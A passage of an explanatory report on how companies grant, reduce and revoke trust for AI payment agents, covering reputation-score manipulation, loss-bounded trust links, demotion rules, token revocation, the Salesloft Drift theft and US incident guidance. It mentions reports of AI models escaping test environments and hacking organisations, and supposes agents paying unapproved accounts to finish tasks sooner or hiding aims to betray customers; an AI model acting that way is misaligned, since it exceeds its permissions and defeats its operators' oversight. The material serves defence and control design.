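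Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle tested several ranking methods on real payments made through x402, a payment system for agents. They measured how often each method's top-ranked seller was the next new seller the buyer paid. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to reach the top of all 813 test buyers' lists.

| Basis of the ranking | Buyer's next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
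|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by customers who share a seller with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers who share a seller with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Manipulating Anduin cost 23 times as much as manipulating the method closest to it in accuracy. Reaching first place cost 20% of the test buyers' total spending over 90 days. But an attacker targeting one buyer would pay much less. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching the top of its list would have cost $291. A seller's rank is also evidence of popularity rather than honesty, because the test measured only whom buyers paid next.

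The guarantee assumes that none of the buyer's existing sellers belongs to the attacker. It also treats money spent at those sellers as lost, although an attacker who can use or resell what he buys there gets some of it back. New sellers have no rating until a customer who shares a seller with the buyer pays them, so honest newcomers still start at a disadvantage.

### Limiting losses with AgentValve

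A buyer may be able to tolerate a manipulated reputation if its possible losses are firmly limited. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that replaces the score with trust links, each with a monetary limit. If the purchasing agent trusts a freight broker up to $3,000, and the broker trusts freight agent F up to $1,000, the purchasing agent can pay F at most $1,000 through that path. It can combine several paths to make a larger payment.

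The system reserves the payment amount on every link on the path until the buyer reports how the job went, so two payments can't rely on the same trust at once. After a good report, it releases the reservation and adds the amount paid to a direct link from the buyer to F. After a bad report, it permanently removes the reserved trust from every link on the path. If the buyer doesn't report by the deadline, the system releases the reservation but adds nothing.

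Let C be the total limit on all links from honest agents to dishonest ones. At any moment, the most that honest agents can lose, L, satisfies

L ≤ C

As with maximum flow, dishonest agents can create identities and trust one another without limit, but every honest payment to them must cross one of the links that make up C. In a simulation with 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed at C, while rules based on the number or value of good reports authorised 10,000 times as much. This result follows from the design, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

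AgentValve also deals with several of the other attacks. A thousand one-cent jobs add only $10 to an agent's links, so trivial work can't justify a large payment. A new seller can buy an initial link from a trusted starting participant for a non-refundable fee equal to the limit it receives, so it gains nothing by splitting the fee among many identities.

False complaints cost money as well, because a malicious buyer must first pay honest agents to earn their trust. If paths can have at most H links, each dollar paid lets the buyer destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With a maximum of six links, a buyer who pays $100 could still destroy up to $500 of trust. The limit also doesn't include refunds, which would let the buyer recover some of the $100.

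The bound on losses applies at any one moment, not over a whole year. Good reports increase C, so an agent that plans to betray its customers can first do honest work to raise the amount it can take. If the manufacturer doesn't notice a missing shipment before the reporting deadline, the same thief can use the released trust to steal again. A longer deadline would help, but would also tie up trust that honest payments need.

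The other drawback is that AgentValve refuses many payments. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions. For 44% of the test payments, no combination of paths could carry the payment, and AgentValve approved only half of the payments even with its loosest limits on paths. On larger and denser artificial networks, it approved nearly all of them. Approving a common payment would cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for shipping a crate but far too much for a one-cent price lookup.

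### Scores inside one organisation

A company that scores only its own agents avoids many of these problems. Its IT department issues the identities, so a stranger can't register a thousand reviewers. Its logs show whether a job took place and how much money was involved, so the company doesn't have to rely on reviewers for those facts. If an employee sabotages a rival team's agent with false complaints, the company knows who submitted them.

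An attacker can still get many identities by taking over existing agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts this as a Sybil attack too, and valid certificates don't prevent it because the hijacked agents are genuine. In Microsoft's toolkit, two hijacked agents that started at 500 could each gain up to 75 points just by repeating successful handshakes with one another. A hijacked agent with a high score could also vouch for one with a low score.

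Employees can whitewash agents as well. In Microsoft's toolkit, a developer whose agent has fallen to 300 points may be able to restore its privileges by registering it again, because most new agents start with more. The developer's employer can prevent this by attaching the old record to the new registration whenever the code and the responsible team are the same, unless the team shows that it has fixed the fault.

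A team that wants its agent promoted can raise the agent's score by giving it mostly easy work. To prevent this, someone outside the team should choose which jobs count towards the score. If other agents' ratings also count, the company should combine ratings from agents run by the same team into one. Otherwise, good ratings from ten copies of a price-checking agent would be counted as ten independent ratings.

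## How trust should rise, fall and be withdrawn

A company that controls its agents' identities and records still has to decide what should change an agent's privileges. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000 unsupervised, and it tries to pay an account that isn't in the supplier register. The company has to decide whether to stop the agent, how quickly, and what would justify letting it pay again.

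### What triggers a demotion

The Cloud Security Alliance's framework promotes agents from Intern to Principal. According to *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026), any significant incident triggers an automatic demotion, and a company can withdraw an agent's autonomy in seconds. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, Microsoft's toolkit restricts the agent until it recovers, mosiddi writes. Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that would immediately cancel an agent's active tokens all along the delegation chain if its reputation dropped suddenly or a monitoring system raised an alarm.

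The alliance's rule depends on how serious a failure is, and Microsoft's on how often failures happen. One fraudulent payment in 2,800 actions is a violation rate of 0.04%, far too low to trigger Microsoft's rule. Thirty harmless attempts to open a forbidden folder would trigger it, although none is a significant incident. The manufacturer needs both kinds of rule, and it has to define "significant" before anything goes wrong.

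The 1% rule also depends on how many actions the company counts at a time. Suppose the agent breaks policy in 0.5% of its actions over the long run, half the permitted rate. If the company checks actions in batches of 100, the agent has about a 9% chance of exceeding 1% in each batch through bad luck. At 50 actions a day, that would mean an undeserved restriction about every three weeks. With batches of 1,000, the chance falls to about 1.4%, but a real problem may take much longer to show up.

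A restricted agent can also lower its violation rate without improving. If one of its first 50 actions broke policy by trying to pay an unknown account, its rate is 2%. Another 50 harmless actions bring the rate down to 1%, and an agent that may only read files can complete those in a day. Reading files provides no evidence that it will stop trying to pay unknown accounts.

### Whether silence is evidence

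Microsoft's toolkit also lowers an agent's score over time if it receives no positive signals. An agent that the company trusted last week but that has been silent since then gradually becomes untrusted. The speed of this decay matters a lot. Suppose a score of 900 has a half-life of 30 days, an invented figure. After t days without a signal, the score is

S(t) = 900 × 2^(−t/30)

The score falls below 700 after about 11 days, which removes the agent from Ring 1, and below 400 after about 35 days, which limits the agent to reading. An agent that files quarterly tax payments would have a score of about 112 by the time the company needed it again.

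An old record should count for less because something may have changed since then, such as the model or the suppliers' invoices. A gap in the record isn't itself evidence that the agent has become worse. A 30-day half-life assumes a 2.3% chance each day that the record stops being relevant. If such changes happen every six months on average, the half-life should be about 125 days. A company that can detect changes directly doesn't need to estimate their likelihood from elapsed time, at least for the parts it checks.

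Another option is to discount the evidence instead of the score. With the same half-life, 2,800 clean actions count as about 1,250 after 35 idle days, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 930 to about one in 415. That is still far more evidence than a new agent has. But the same discount would be too lenient on an agent with a bad record. Under the beta reputation score, an agent with one good outcome and four bad ones scores 0.29, and 60 idle days would raise this to 0.38. Failures should therefore stay on the record until someone has fixed their cause.

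The best argument for reducing an idle agent's privileges is that an attacker who took over the agent could use them at once, while removing them disrupts almost nothing because nobody is using them. This argument has little to do with the agent's character. The company can return the privileges when the next job arrives, which also avoids giving the agent's team a reason to run pointless tasks to keep its score up.

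Missing logs are much more worrying when the agent is still working. If payments keep leaving the company's account but the agent's logs have stopped arriving, somebody may have disabled the monitoring. The company should then suspend the agent immediately, much as BeyondCorp re-evaluated a laptop that stopped sending updates.

### How much an agent can do before it is stopped

If a hijacked agent takes r actions a minute, the company needs d minutes to detect the problem, and the agent's token then remains valid for another ℓ minutes, the number of actions at risk is

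N = r × (d + ℓ)

This assumes that the company refuses to renew the token once it has detected the problem. In the worst case, the agent has just received a new token, so ℓ is the token's full lifetime. At 50 actions a minute, the results are:

| Time to detection | 60-minute token | 5-minute token | Service checks for cancellation at every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,500 | 750 | 500 |
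| 24 hours | 75,000 | 72,250 | 72,000 |

Short-lived tokens help a lot if the company notices the problem quickly, but hardly at all if it takes a day to notice. A limit on the agent's speed helps in both cases. The purchasing agent normally takes about 50 actions a day, so a cap of one a minute wouldn't inconvenience anyone, and it would reduce every figure in the table by 98%.

Attackers have also become faster. Woodruff cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders now take 29 minutes on average to break out of the first system they enter. The fastest took 27 seconds, and would have moved on well before a five-minute token expired. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies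 and critical infrastructure. The agents use familiar techniques, but at greater speed and scale. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency also urged advance authorization. For the manufacturer, this could mean deciding now that the night-shift engineer may stop the purchasing agent without first reaching the finance manager.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

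In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales websites, and many let Drift read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Between March and June, an intruder had gained access to the GitHub account where Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept code, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

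From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google's threat researchers published their findings on 26 August and estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Two days later, they warned that tokens for Drift's other connections were also at risk, after finding that the attackers had read email in a few Google Workspace accounts.

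Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the cancellation. If the attackers could renew the tokens, a shorter lifetime would have done little to stop them. Tying each token to a private key would have been a better defence, and in its August post NIST recommends a protocol that does this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. But it would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys where the intruder couldn't reach them.

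Cancelling the tokens also didn't undo the theft. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers had sometimes pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. A commenter on NIST's post, from the company Atsign, argued that revocation has to apply to data already delivered. A company can't take back stolen documents, but it can replace every secret that a compromised agent was able to read. To do this quickly, it needs to have listed those secrets before the theft.

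### Cancelling access along a chain

Revocation is harder when several people have authorised the same agent. Suppose the finance manager's authority reaches the bank checker through the purchasing agent, while an auditor has authorised the bank checker directly. Let G₁ be the permissions that reach the bank checker through the purchasing agent, and G₂ those that come from the auditor. The bank checker can use

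G₁ ∪ G₂

If the company cancels the link from the finance manager to the purchasing agent, the bank checker should keep G₂ and lose anything that was only in G₁. The VERA system in Zhou and Zhang's survey follows this rule.

That rule works well when the finance manager resigns, but it could be dangerous if someone has hijacked the purchasing agent. The bank checker may have saved false information from the purchasing agent, and the auditor's valid grant doesn't make that information true. After a hijacking, the company should also suspend the agents that received work from the hijacked one until the company has checked what they received.

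Cancelling tokens may not stop work that is already under way. Zhou and Zhang warn that a queued action can remain pending after its approval has ended. If a payment request timed out, an automatic retry might pay the supplier twice. The company therefore has to find and stop pending work as well as cancel credentials.

Withdrawing access is also harder when another organisation has issued one of the tokens. When the bank checker contacts the supplier's bank, the bank's server gives it a token that the manufacturer can't cancel. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets organisations send one another signed notices of security events, such as a cancelled session or a changed credential. If the manufacturer sent such a notice, the bank could end the bank checker's access at once. But the manufacturer can send it only after somebody has detected the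 problem, so the notice reduces ℓ and leaves d unchanged. The bank also has to decide which senders to believe, since a false notice could cut off a healthy agent.

### US guidance on agents that go out of control

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents that an agent itself causes. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that use such agents may also apply it.

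The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. An action that follows from prompt injection doesn't count as uninstructed, because an outsider directed it. If the purchasing agent paid a fraudster because of a malicious email, the manufacturer would have an ordinary security incident, but if the agent paid an unapproved account to finish its task sooner, that could be a control incident. The manufacturer may not know which it is dealing with in the first few minutes, so it should be able to stop the agent the same way in both cases.

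NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to write down how they will respond to particular scenarios and to enforce those responses automatically. They also recommend building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, agreeing on how to score the severity of incidents, and running drills. The advice also covers near-misses, so the manufacturer would investigate the attempt to pay an unknown account even though the payment system refused it.

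Restarting an agent should take more thought than suspending it. In recovery, the agencies' practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. Johnson reports that they also want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The manufacturer could sensibly let software suspend the agent within seconds and leave the decision to restart it to a named manager. If an executive had to approve the first suspension, a fast attack could be over before anyone reached her.

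### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari's November 2026 proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the manufacturer tested its purchasing agent on 2,800 invoices in English and then bought a company in Japan. The test results are still valid, but they don't apply to Japanese invoices.

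Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims such as "this agent reads our suppliers' invoices accurately". The company's policy then turns those claims into permissions, up to a fixed ceiling. The policy might limit the agent to preparing the Japanese suppliers' payments for approval, while leaving its authority over the other suppliers' payments unchanged. The agent can regain the authority it lost once it passes tests on Japanese invoices. This is more precise than moving the agent down a whole tier, and the agent doesn't lose anything just because time has passed.

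Each change in authority also gets a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In his example, the system approves a trading order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because its epoch is out of date, and it needs a completely new approval. Shajari links this to a purchasing problem that the security group OWASP has described, in which a company lowers a user's spending limit but the agent completes a purchase with the token it received earlier.

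Shajari tested a prototype on scripted trading scenarios in which authority should shrink, recover or stay the same. The prototype's local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. This is evidence that the software follows its own rules in one field, but it doesn't show that the approach reduces losses.

The approach also relies on somebody listing the conditions under which each piece of evidence applies. If nobody recorded that the invoice tests were in English, buying the Japanese company wouldn't change anything. Shajari acknowledges that the system can reject an outdated action only if it has observed the change that made it outdated. There can also be a gap between the final check and the payment. To close it, the payment system has to check the epoch and send the money as a single operation.

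### The cost of too little trust

Keeping every agent in a low tier to avoid these problems can make the most dangerous actions less safe, because the people who approve actions may get more requests than they can properly check. Suppose the finance manager has an hour a day for approvals and a proper check takes three minutes, so she can check 20 payments. If the agent sends her 100 and she can't tell which are risky, a bad payment has only a 20% chance of getting a proper check. If the agent may pay routine invoices by itself and sends her only the 20 riskiest payments, she can check all of them.

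Attackers already exploit this kind of fatigue. NIST compares it to a trick in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to that person's phone until they approve one to make the requests stop. NIST mentions one remedy, an approved "flight plan", in which the user agrees to a series of actions in advance instead of confirming each step.

Easy demotion has costs too. Let π be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the loss if a hijacked agent keeps running until someone has investigated, and D the cost of stopping a healthy agent for that long. Suspending the agent is worthwhile when

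πH > (1 − π)D

or π > D/(D + H). If H is $50,000 and an afternoon without the agent costs $500, the company should suspend it even if only about 1% of such alarms are genuine. This is a strong argument for a quick suspension, but not for a long one, because D grows with every hour that suppliers wait for their money.

An attacker can also get an agent suspended on purpose. If one blocked payment is enough to suspend the agent, a rival could send it malicious emails on the last day of every month. False complaints would have the same effect in a system that counts ratings. All ten copies of the agent may respond to the same email, so the manufacturer could lose its whole payment service at once. Saul (2026), who leads a team at Amazon Web Services that responds to customers' security incidents, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and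 how much harm doing nothing would cause. The manufacturer might let a suspended agent keep drafting payments while clerks approve the urgent ones. It should also test what happens when someone tampers with a trust score, which is one of the nine kinds of fault that Microsoft's toolkit can simulate.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave behind changes that need to be undone. Microsoft's toolkit records the steps of a job and, if a later one fails, runs actions that compensate for the earlier ones in reverse order. This works well for a database entry but less well for an email that has already been sent, where the best compensation is usually a follow-up email.

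### The way back

Woodruff describes five gates for promotion but doesn't say how a demoted agent regains its level. If it has to go through the usual promotion process, an agent that drops from Senior to Intern needs at least six weeks to return. That delay may be reasonable after a fraudulent payment but absurd after a false alarm. If agents can't be restored quickly, staff also have a reason to hide incidents or weaken the alarms.

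The company can avoid this by separating suspension from demotion. Software suspends the agent at once, and a person then decides within a fixed time, perhaps four hours, whether to demote it. The team that runs the agent should be able to challenge the evidence, and someone outside that team should make the decision. What the agent needs to do to return depends on the cause:

| Cause | What should happen before the agent pays unsupervised again |
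|---|---|
| False alarm | correct the record and restore the agent's full privileges |
| Honest mistake | fix the fault, rerun the failed case and similar ones, then start with small payments |
| Hijacking | replace its credentials, restore a clean copy of its memory and close the route the attacker used |
| Unknown | keep it under supervision until someone finds the cause |

After fixing an agent, the company needs new evidence that it is reliable, because the old record comes from the faulty version. If the agent used to get one in 50 changes of bank details wrong, about 150 correct changes in a row would be good evidence that its error rate is now lower. The company can run many of these tests in a day by replaying old requests. Restoring trust in small steps limits the damage if the tests missed something, as happened when Waymo returned to freeways.

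### Making more actions reversible

Besides promoting an agent, a company can let it do more without asking by making its mistakes easier to undo. For example, the agent could submit payments of up to $50,000 by itself, but the payment system would hold each one for 24 hours, during which the finance manager could cancel it.

In the earlier example of a promoted agent, an honest mistake had a 0.1% chance and a hijacking or hidden aim had a 0.5% chance, which gave a maximum expected loss of $300 for each $50,000 payment. If u is the share of bad payments that nobody notices during the hold, the bound becomes

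(e + h + s) × L × u

If the company catches 90% of bad payments in time, u is 0.1 and the bound falls to $30. That is less than the $102.50 the company accepted when the agent was new and had a $5,000 limit. Unlike a good record, a hold reduces the loss from all three causes.

The hold also gives the company more time to detect an attack. In the earlier table, a hijacked agent with a 60-minute token could take 3,500 actions before it was stopped. If all of them were payments with a 24-hour hold, the company could still cancel every one. But a hold would have done little for Salesloft's customers, because the attackers were copying data, and copied data can't be recalled. Holds also delay urgent payments, and they are useless if nobody checks the queue.

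For payments, the manufacturer would do better to introduce the hold before raising the agent's limit. It can then use the agent's record to set the length of the hold. A payment to a supplier's usual account might wait four hours, while the first payment to a new account waits three days, however good the agent's record is. The agent should still need permission each time for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential files to another company.
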